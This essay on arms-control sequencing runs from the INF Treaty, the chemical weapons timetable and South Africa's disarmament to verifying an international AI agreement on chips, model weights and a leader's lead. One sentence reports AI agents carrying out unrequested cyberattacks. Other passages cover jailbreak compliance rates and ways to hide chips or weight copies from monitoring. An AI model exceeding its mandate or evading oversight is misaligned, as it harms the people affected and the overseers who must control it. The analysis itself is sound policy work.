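The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It set equal limits rather than equal percentage cuts. Both sides had to reach zero, so the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. From June 1988, they had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest, with the same interim ceiling for both after 29 months. Both sides finished on time.

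Moscow also dropped its old objection to counting weapons still in service. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and the missiles' locations, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists before most of the missiles were destroyed.

The treaty avoided the hardest problem, though. Each side could remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, and each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that could reach the other's territory. Both still had a large deterrent, so neither could have gained much by hiding a few intermediate-range missiles.

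The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, required states to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous chemical weapons within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. The first steps were small so that states could gain experience and confidence before they gave up much. The two states with the largest stockpiles missed most of the deadlines.

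| Share destroyed | Original deadline | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | April 2000 | 1997 | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | 2023 | 2017 |

The United States finished 16 years late, and 11 years after the latest extended deadline the convention allowed. Both countries were late mainly for practical reasons. Russia was short of money, and many Americans living near the stockpiles opposed burning the weapons there. Neither country used the other's lateness as a reason to stop.

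They could be patient because both had nuclear weapons, so a temporary advantage in nerve gas did not threaten either one's survival. But Russia may not have given up all its chemical weapons. In March 2018, about five months after Russia announced that it had finished destroying them, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

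### Why smaller steps can help

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the advantage of dividing a bargain into small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Neither wants to pay first, because the other might then not pay. If they take turns paying small amounts, either can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one payment.

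In the payoff example used earlier, a side that let the other go first could gain 30 by not finishing the exchange. If the two sides divide the exchange into ten equal steps, each completed step is worth 1 to the leader and 3 to the follower, and a side that fails to respond to the other's step gains only 3 more than it would by responding. A penalty just above 3 is therefore enough to make each side respond, whereas the undivided exchange needed a penalty above 30. Losing a trade agreement might be a large enough penalty for a single step, but it is unlikely to be large enough for the whole exchange.

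The prospect of losing later steps can be part of the penalty for stopping. A leader that stops in the first round gains 3 but may lose nine more rounds worth 1 each. By the eighth round only two more are left, so the leader would do better to stop. The follower gains more from each round and has a reason to continue until almost the end.

But without an outside penalty, the last step fails. In round ten, the side that moves second has no later rounds to lose, so it will not give up its share. The side that moves first foresees this and does not begin the round. That makes round nine the last, and the same reasoning rules it out, then round eight, and so on back to the first. Real governments may not reason so far ahead, but they would certainly think about the last step.

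Small steps also do not change how confident each side must be that the other will respond. In one round taken by itself, a leader that goes first gains 1 if the follower responds and loses 4 if it doesn't, so it still needs to think a response is at least 80 percent likely. But if the leader is wrong, it loses a tenth as much and learns something about the follower.

The calculation also depends on each side noticing at once when the other has stopped. A side that could fake three steps before inspectors noticed would gain 9, so the penalty would have to be three times as large. The steps should therefore come no faster than inspectors can check them.

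In a 2002 paper, *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas studied what happens when neither side can take back a step. In their model, one side can punish the other for stopping only by stopping too, so there must always be further steps left to withhold. Cooperation grows gradually, and if its benefits diminish smoothly, it never reaches the level that would be best for both sides, however patient they are.

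A simple case shows why the steps shrink. Suppose that each unit of disarmament by the other side is worth *b* a year to a state, that each unit of its own costs it *k* a year, and that it values next year δ times as much as this one. Both sides take one step a year at the same time, and each step is *r* times the size of the last. Neither then gains by stopping as long as

*r* ≥ *k*/(δ*b*)

If *b* is 2, *k* is 1 and δ is 0.9, *r* must be at least 5/9. The two sides could start by giving up 44 percent of their original weapons, then 25 percent, then 14 percent, and so on. After ten steps they would have eliminated 99.7 percent, but a side that started with 20,000 warheads would still have 56.

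The chemical weapons schedule did the opposite, requiring 1 percent of the cuts in the first step and 55 percent in the last. Small first steps make sense if the main problem is that the two sides don't yet trust each other, as in Kydd's work on reassurance, while small last steps help if it is the temptation to cheat at the end. A schedule for a decisive capability might need both, with the largest cuts in the middle.

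One side can also begin without an agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, published in 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood advised a country to announce a small concession, carry it out, and invite its rival to respond in whatever way it chose. If the rival responded, the next concession could be larger. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush did something similar when he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced comparable cuts eight days later. But Osgood wanted the country to keep its ability to retaliate throughout, so his method cannot lead to complete disarmament.

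### When the last few weapons matter most

The ten-step calculation depends on a tenth of the weapons providing a tenth of the advantage. This is roughly true of tanks, but not of nuclear weapons. A country with 100 bombs has most of the coercive power of a country with 1,000, especially if its rival has none. The table shows what happens to the original temptation of 30 when the advantage is spread less evenly.

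| Where the advantage lies | Gain from stopping at each of the first nine steps | Gain from stopping at the last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly | 3 | 3 |
| Four-fifths in the last tenth of the weapons | About 0.7 | 24 |
| All in the last copy | 0 | 30 |

In the second row, the two sides can complete nine steps with very little trust, but they then face a temptation almost as large as the original one. Completing the nine steps also gives little evidence of what will happen at the tenth, because a government that intends to keep its last bombs would complete them too.

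The two sides could divide the last tenth again, going from 100 bombs to 50 and then to 10. This helps until so few bombs remain that inspectors might miss an equal number of hidden ones. Governments usually stop at that point, as the INF parties in effect did by keeping their other nuclear weapons.

### What could an AI agreement divide?

Model weights are the extreme case in the last row. A developer that deletes 99 of its 100 copies of a model has lost nothing, because it can make more from the one it kept. A leader could hand over its older models first and its newest last, but it would then keep most of its advantage until the last step.

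Chips are much easier to divide, since each one adds a little capacity and inspectors can count them. The two sides could move a tenth of their chips at a time into monitored data centers, where companies could keep using them for permitted work. Equal percentages would revive the dispute of 1962, because a leader with seven times as much compute would still have seven times as much unmonitored compute after every step but the last. An equal ceiling, as in the INF Treaty, would require the leader to move far more chips.

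New chips could also add unmonitored capacity faster than the schedule removes it. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, it will be two and a half times as large after a year. A country that kept pace and moved a tenth of its original chips into monitored centers would still have more than twice as much unmonitored capacity as when it started. An AI agreement would therefore need something like the American rule of 1962. For every new unmonitored chip, the owner would have to move an extra old one into a monitored center or destroy it.

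Governments could also adopt the caps on training computation that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and lower them in stages. But a cap just above the follower's largest training run would stop the leader immediately and wouldn't affect the follower until it caught up. Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect better algorithms to weaken any fixed cap, so they want experts to revise it regularly. At each revision, the two sides could argue again about which was giving up more. And because a government can lift a cap overnight, it doesn't give up its capability by accepting one.

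Access to running models is the easiest thing to hand out in small amounts. A leader could grant it month by month and withdraw it if the follower stopped admitting inspectors. The threat of losing access could be the small penalty that keeps the follower cooperating. It would not restrain the leader, because the follower would have nothing left once the leader cut it off.

If inspectors needed three months to check each step, ten steps would take two and a half years, far longer than the American lead in AI models.

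Limits on chips could still make the last copy of a model less valuable, just as Moscow hoped to make warheads useless by destroying the missiles first. A hidden copy running on a few dozen chips can do only a limited amount of work. If coercing a rival takes thousands of copies running at once, most of the advantage comes from the chips, and the two sides could remove it gradually. But if one copy could find a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces, nearly all the temptation to keep a hidden copy would remain until the last step, however many steps came before it.

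## How could a leader prove that it has given up a decisive capability?

Relinquishment means giving up a capability in a way that its owner cannot quickly reverse. A leader that says it has done this is claiming that it destroyed everything it declared, that it kept nothing undeclared, and that it could not rebuild the capability before other countries had time to react. Inspectors can watch the destruction, as they did with the INF missiles. To rule out a hidden remainder, they also need to know how much the leader ever had. Inspectors call a declaration correct if the declared items are as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Completeness is hardest to establish for the country that has produced the most, because a small percentage error in a large total can be a large amount.

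### Reconstructing what a country produced

A bomb is easy to hide, but the plutonium or enriched uranium inside it came from large plants that kept records. Inspectors can estimate how much material those plants ever made, subtract what the country used up or lost, and compare the result with its declared stock.

To estimate how much plutonium a country has made, inspectors start with its reactors. A typical production reactor makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it generates for a day, so a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs for 300 days makes about 270 kilograms. If the operating records are missing or suspect, physicists can examine the reactor itself. In 1993 Steve Fetter proposed methods for doing this that he called nuclear archaeology. In one method, physicists take samples from a reactor's graphite core. Neutrons gradually change the trace elements in the graphite,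 so the samples indicate how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. In good conditions the estimate may be accurate to within a few percent.

An error of 3 percent is acceptable for a small plutonium programme but not for a large one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. In a stock of 50 kilograms, a 3 percent error is 1.5 kilograms, too little for a bomb. In 100 tonnes it is 3 tonnes, enough for 375 bombs. In 1996 the United States announced that it had made or acquired about 111 tonnes of plutonium, and that its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find. Poor early measurements and material stuck in pipes and waste probably explain most of the gap, but 2.8 tonnes is enough for 350 bombs. Foreign inspectors, with less access, would be unlikely to do better.

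Enriched uranium is also hard to reconstruct. Natural uranium is about 0.711 percent uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. An enrichment plant splits it into a product rich in uranium-235 and a much larger amount of depleted waste, called tails. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal what comes out, so

*P* = *F* × (*x*<sub>f</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>) / (*x*<sub>p</sub> − *x*<sub>t</sub>)

*F* is the weight of uranium fed in, *P* is the weight of the product, and the three *x* terms are the percentages of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, or tails. A plant that takes in 1,000 tonnes can make 4,582 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium if the tails are 0.30 percent, but only 4,471 kilograms if they are 0.31 percent. An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the tails therefore changes the calculated output by 111 kilograms, enough for about four bombs by the IAEA's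 measure.

### South Africa's seven devices

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It completed one demonstration device and five bombs, and left a seventh device unfinished, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020). It had secretly dismantled the weapons by 1991, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not admit to the programme until March 1993.

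The IAEA began checking South Africa's uranium before it officially knew there had been any bombs. The pilot plant at Pelindaba had made highly enriched uranium between January 1978 and November 1989, apart from a break of about two years. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy in the plant's uranium-235 balance. The managers had measured the product carefully but had no proper system for measuring the waste, known as tails. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, one inspector recalls that the South Africans attached no value to the tails and hauled them away.

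The inspectors were lucky that South Africa had kept fifteen years of operating records, although the rules required only five. The records showed which parts of the plant had been running, what went in and out and, from 1980, how much electricity it used. The inspector used them to reconstruct the plant's history and estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could reasonably have made. He says he did so without knowing what South Africa had declared, which makes the result more convincing. The agency found the records consistent with the declared production and concluded that it had "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, which is weaker than finding that it was complete.

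The same team visited two sites that had been part of the weapons programme and did not recognize either. At Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had prepared a site for a nuclear test, its officials told the team that a metal building was an air force store and workshop. The team also saw Building 5000 at Pelindaba, where scientists had done some of the early work on the bomb.

But the bombs' uranium was on South Africa's list. Another inspector told PNNL that the South Africans had melted it into ingots, put them in a safe and presented them to the agency as part of the initial inventory. Counting the material was therefore useful even while the government was hiding its past use, because a country whose uranium is all accounted for has none left for a secret bomb.

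After South Africa's admission in 1993, the IAEA sent about a dozen people to recheck the material. Only one employee, Robert Kelley, had the clearance to examine the weapon designs. His job was hard because South Africa had already destroyed most of the weapon parts and records. Kelley (2023) concludes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. A leader that rushed to destroy its equipment to show good faith could make its own claim harder to prove.

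Kelley judges that the team did confirm South Africa's declarations. The team had some advantages it would not have when inspecting a leader, most importantly that the programme was small. Each bomb used about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so a 10 percent error in a stock of 400 kilograms would not have hidden enough for another bomb of that crude design. The government also wanted inspectors to believe it and let them go wherever they asked. Even so, Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that when the agency reported in September 1993, it was still checking the production of low-enriched uranium. The agency later lost most of its detailed records of the 1993 visits, and in 2009 a clerk destroyed some that had turned up the year before.

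### What destruction leaves behind

At Vastrap, workers filled the test shafts with sand and barrels of concrete. The first inspector told PNNL that the aim was to make reopening a shaft harder and more expensive than drilling a new one. This is a sensible standard for irreversibility, but it only ensures that a country would have to start again, which is cheaper for a country that has done it before.

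South Africa kept highly enriched uranium as well as its experience. In a reply to a parliamentary question, published by the monitoring site People's Assembly, the government says it still stores the uranium and has neither diluted it nor sent it to the United States. The IAEA monitors the uranium remotely around the clock and makes unannounced visits. The Center for Public Integrity estimated the stock at about 220 kilograms in 2015, enough for four bombs of the old design. The IAEA assumes that a country with such uranium in metal form could turn it into bomb components in seven to ten days. South Africa's disarmament is widely accepted because other governments believe it doesn't want the bomb back and would probably get some warning if it tried to rebuild it.

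Know-how also survived. Kelley found that in 1993 the former bomb plant was making magnets of a size and strength used in uranium centrifuges, and he thinks this work may have helped A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which supplied Libya and Iran.

In 1946 Lilienthal's consultants counted on the United States keeping the know-how of its experienced scientists and engineers after it handed over its plants. This was meant to reassure Americans, but to Moscow it implied that American disarmament could never be complete.

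Know-how fades if nobody uses it. In the 2000s American weapons makers found that they could no longer make Fogbank, a secret warhead material they had last produced in the 1980s. Most of the people who understood it had left, and few records remained. Relearning the process took years and cost about $69 million. A leader that really stops should find it harder to restart as time passes, but inspectors have no good way to measure how much know-how it has lost.

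### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that China might want to steal American AI companies' model weights, chips, and knowledge of how to train models. A leader giving up its AI capability would have to account for the same assets.

Model weights are the hardest case because they are so easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can account for uranium because every extra kilogram requires feed, electricity and time, but copying a model uses hardly anything they could add up afterwards. The leader's computer logs might show some copying, but the leader could alter them. So there is no general way to prove that every copy is gone.

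A leader can prove something narrower, that one particular device no longer holds the model. The computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the basic method in 2010. In a simple version, the inspector disconnects the device from everything else and sends it enough random data to fill its memory. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device has room for it only if it overwrites whatever was there. The inspector then asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data back. If a one-terabyte model remains on a device with 10 terabytes of memory, the device will be missing a tenth of the data, and 50 requests have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing the gap.

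The proof fails if the device has memory that the inspector doesn't know about, or can fetch the missing data from another machine. It also doesn't rule out copies made earlier, so the leader could pass the test on every server it owns and still have the model on a drive stored elsewhere.

The leader may not know how many copies of its model exist. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that found neither data centers nor AI laboratories secure enough to stop a capable state from stealing model weights. If a rival had already stolen the model, a leader that deleted all its own copies would leave the rival with the only one, so even an honest leader has a reason to keep a copy.

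Inspectors would have a better chance with models that developers have not yet trained, because they could control what leaves the data center from the start. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers under Plan A whose outside connections are so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and where guards search people for drives. Connections that slow would make ordinary business difficult. For a one-terabyte model to take ten years to leak, the connection could carry only about 25,000 bits a second, or roughly 3,000 characters of text, which is enough to serve perhaps a few dozen customers at once.

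Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest model locking, which would restrict the hardware a model can run on. Locking would not restrict an unlocked copy made beforehand.

Training methods are no easier to give up, because the staff remember them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would ban some AI research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. These checks might reveal that someone is still doing the research, but they cannot show that nobody remembers how to do it. A leader can at least end its monopoly on the methods by publishing them, as Plan A would require. But this spreads the capability instead of removing it, and other countries would still wonder whether the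 leader had published everything.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

Chips are more like uranium. A few companies design them and a few factories make them. Inspectors can count chips, move them to a monitored site or watch a machine crush them, but the main difficulty is finding them all.

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, most are hard to hide because they are in enormous data centers that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC.

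A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, quotes a more detailed estimate from a supplement to the plan. The supplement considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. The authors think this effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

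This is a share of the world's compute, whereas Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 percent to China's own chips. The difference is large, because if China has about a tenth of the world total, 1.4 percent of the world's compute is 14 percent of China's. According to the follow-up post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Smuggling is one reason to be cautious about customer records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Nvidia's records would not reliably show where these chips ended up, though many are probably in data centers large enough for inspectors to find by other means.

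Nobody outside China knows how much compute the country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to estimate the total in two ways, by adding up the chips China could have obtained and by working out how many it would need to train and run its models. Inspectors could check a declaration in the same way. The declaration is more likely to be complete if two independent estimates agree with it, as with the pilot plant at Pelindaba.

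The leader again has more to prove. Suppose there are 100 million AI chips in the world, with 72 percent in the United States and 10 percent in China, and each country could hide 1.5 percent of its own. The United States could hide 1.08 million chips and China 150,000. To give China equal assurance, the United States would have to account for all but about 0.2 percent of its chips. American companies buy chips openly, which should help, but Chinese inspectors would have to trust the companies' records.

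### How long before the hidden chips become dangerous?

Plan A estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and so gain a decisive advantage. Its reasoning is that progress depends heavily on compute and a secret project would have very little. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement was baffled that the project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. In the scenario, the pause begins about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence, and the secret project can read nearly all the research published afterwards.

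A rough calculation suggests that the estimate is plausible but sensitive to its assumptions. If progress were simply proportional to compute, a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need about 13 years to do what a company with a fifth of them could do in one. If the leading company had only a tenth, the secret project would need less than seven. Better algorithms would shorten either period. Plan A therefore tries to slow improvements in algorithms and get most progress from adding monitored chips, which a secret project could not copy the way it could copy an algorithm.

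The MIRI draft would search for chips in more ways, combining supply-chain records and compulsory reporting with intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. It would also need to find more chips, because it prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and 1,000 H100 chips could do that many in about 12 days. No search is likely to rule out a hidden stock that small. A single illegal run just over the limit might not be dangerous, since some models available in 2025 had used more calculations. But the permitted frontier would not advance under the draft, so a secret project could take as long as it needed to pass that frontier.

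Under Plan A the monitored frontier keeps moving, which makes a small hidden stock less useful. But both sides also accumulate huge numbers of chips that they could turn to forbidden research if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson, whose criticism the follow-up post reports, calls this "dry tinder". It makes breakout easier, in which a country leaves or cheats on the agreement and quickly rebuilds the forbidden capability.

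### Controlling use instead of proving absence

A leader might reply that it does not need to prove it has deleted a model if both sides jointly supervise the large data centers needed to run it at scale. South Africa's remaining uranium is a modest precedent, since the country still owns it but could not use it without the IAEA noticing.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. No comparable effort could prove that a file no longer exists.

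But joint control protects a country only if

time to notice a breach + time to stop it < time to exploit it

A country that cheated on a missile ban might need months to build new missiles, but a government that seized the monitored data centers on its own soil could load a hidden model in hours. Inspectors would notice the seizure immediately, but they could not stop it. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's newest computers are within the other's reach, so a side that broke the deal could expect to lose them.

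The essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone would still have to decide whether an anomaly in the compute accounts was a bookkeeping error or a sign of a covert project. The United States could tolerate a 2.8-tonne gap in its plutonium records because nobody had to decide within hours whether to bomb something in response.

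## Should an AI leader keep its advantage until controls work?

A leader that can't rule out that its rival is hiding chips, and could never take back a model it had shared, has an obvious reason to stay ahead until somebody solves those problems. Several American proposals for AI would have the leader keep its advantage until controls work, as Baruch's plan for atomic energy did in 1946. The most influential come from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

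### From the entente to pacing

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would do this by building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to take the same bargain than to keep competing. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The United States kept its bombs under that programme, so the comparison suggests that the coalition would share AI's benefits without handing over the capability.

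Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls for American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. To get there, the United States would stop chip smuggling, end Chinese firms' rental of American chips in foreign data centers, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In return, China would get talks on AI safety. Anthropic already supports such talks but expects them to be most productive while the United States has a large lead.

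In June 2026 Amodei said more about who could join the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. "Less naturally aligned" countries could enter later by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors, but it didn't make membership depend on Soviet domestic policy.

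Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recounts that at the start of 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He called for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems advance. Companies would admit outside evaluators, then democracies would agree on common limits and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though he said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

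The essay's condition about China matters most for the sequencing problem. In passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei wrote that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A larger slowdown would let the Chinese projects pull ahead. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this request proof of American hegemony. China's foreign ministry also objected, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026).

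In November, Amodei restated the international step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Most of the essay's proposals are for American law, including a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a significantly better model to develop the next one.

This plan departs from the 1946 sequence in one way. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, so a company in the leading country would open up first. The evaluators would come from independent groups such as METR, an American organization that tests AI models, and Beijing would have to trust their findings.

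### Why a leader might need its lead

A leader can slow down alone only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose it is *L* months ahead and both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the leader halves its speed, the follower catches up after 2*L* months. By then the leader has done *L* months' worth of work, so it has delayed its own progress by *L* months. Stopping completely for *L* months would produce the same delay. However the leader spreads out its slowdown, it can delay its progress by at most *L* months before the follower catches up.

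Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety work. The lead that Anthropic wants by 2028 would allow a delay of that length, but the three-to-eight-month lead measured in 2026 would not. He can therefore ask American companies to slow down and ask Washington to widen their lead without contradicting himself.

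The leader can probably delay longer than this calculation implies. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay close partly by copying American models, and a follower that copies slows down when the leader does. If a share *c* of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, the longest delay becomes *L*/(1 − *c*). With a six-month lead and half of the follower's progress coming from copying, the leader could delay for 12 months instead of six.

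Anthropic also thinks that in a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models.

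These figures are good evidence that Chinese safeguards against misuse were weaker, but much poorer evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of its AI. The incident that helped change Amodei's mind happened at an American company, and he acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Sharing early also risks a mistake that the leader cannot correct, because it can't take back a model it has shared, and a chip sold today can train models for several years. Lilienthal's consultants held back information in 1946 for the same reason. This is a strong argument for withholding weights and training methods until late in any sequence. It is a weaker argument for withholding access to running models, which the leader can cut off. Waiting also has a risk, because a follower refused chips for long enough may build an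 industry that the leader can no longer influence.

### When is a lead leverage?

Chips are the most useful thing the leader has to bargain with. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It cites another estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A follower that far behind has a lot to gain from a deal that lets it buy chips.

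But a restriction gives the follower a reason to agree only if agreeing would end it. If Washington keeps its export controls whatever China does about safety, the controls may slow China down, but China gains no chips by cooperating. The coalition of June 2026 does offer chips as a reward, but it requires domestic political change in return, which the Chinese leadership is unlikely to accept for chips.

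In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose threatening to restrict trade to push China towards a mutual pacing deal. They think China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Their proposal is closer to ordinary bargaining than Amodei's November formula, because the pressure is meant to produce an agreement that binds both sides.

The leader also can't use the same lead both to slow down for safety work and to bargain. If it uses a 12-month lead to slow down, it will reach the later stages of a negotiation with no lead in models. It would still have its advantage in compute, but that gives it leverage only if it is willing to trade chips. If it keeps the lead for bargaining instead, it gets none of the extra time for safety work that justified having the lead.

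### Is any plausible lead long enough?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project counters that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

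Much of the disagreement depends on how much extra time safety research needs. If it needs one year, a leader with a one-year lead can do the work alone and negotiate afterwards. If it needs ten, no lead anyone has proposed would be long enough, and the agreement has to come before the most dangerous systems do. Nobody knows which estimate is right, and a leader that wrongly bets on one year will have used up its lead by the time it finds out.

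Lifland also estimates the effect of the November measures. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months, a large part of the present lead. Anthropic's own measures are much smaller. Its experimental 14-day waiting period would delay the same milestone by about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout, and its six-week delay in training a new model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These modelled figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic is far from the limit set by its own rule and could slow down further without waiting for a bigger lead over China.

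### What does the winner do next?

The essayist Gwern Branwen has asked supporters of an AI race what the winner is supposed to do while its rivals catch up. A leader that builds superintelligence a year early has a year to do something it couldn't do before. It could stop its rivals by force or sabotage, which few supporters of a lead openly recommend. It could keep trying to stay ahead, which would leave the race unresolved, or it could offer its rivals terms.

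Amodei's entente is an answer of the last kind, because the coalition would use a temporary lead to win a lasting one. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules for AI. The weakness is that China could reopen those rules in 2030 if the leader hasn't stopped it from catching up. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not reach an agreement on international control in that time.

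*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the reason for racing to build superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader gets it. If it would not, there is much less reason to race. The risk of attack exists even if the leader could control its own systems.

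The argument is a stronger objection to the entente than to the pacing essays. Amodei now wants to slow American development and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their successors without human involvement. But he still asks for a lead large enough to frighten a rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Chinese leaders might then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development.

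Powell's condition for preventive war, a large and sudden shift in power, supports the same conclusion. A lead that widens slowly may never meet that condition. Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression, and that may be right once the lead exists, but the danger of war is greatest while the follower can still prevent the lead.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this danger. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would act to stop a rival that was close to controlling superintelligence. It would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centers or their power supply, and as a last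 resort bomb them. Knowing this, each side would hold back from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

If they are right, a leader may be unable to keep its advantage until controls work, because rivals would act before the advantage became decisive. They still want the United States to compete in AI and to keep chips away from terrorists and other reckless users, but they advise against a rush for a monopoly on superintelligence.

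Critics, among them Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at the research institute RAND, doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before its rival crosses a threshold that nobody can define precisely. The saboteur might not act in time, particularly if the decisive advance is a better algorithm instead of a bigger data center, or it might attack a project that was never close to the threshold.

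Sabotage may also achieve too little. American compute is spread over many sites, and a company can restart a ruined training run from a saved copy of the weights, so a cyberattack might set it back by weeks. Bombing data centers in the United States would do more lasting damage, but it would risk nuclear war, so Washington might believe a threat of cyberattack but not a threat of bombing.

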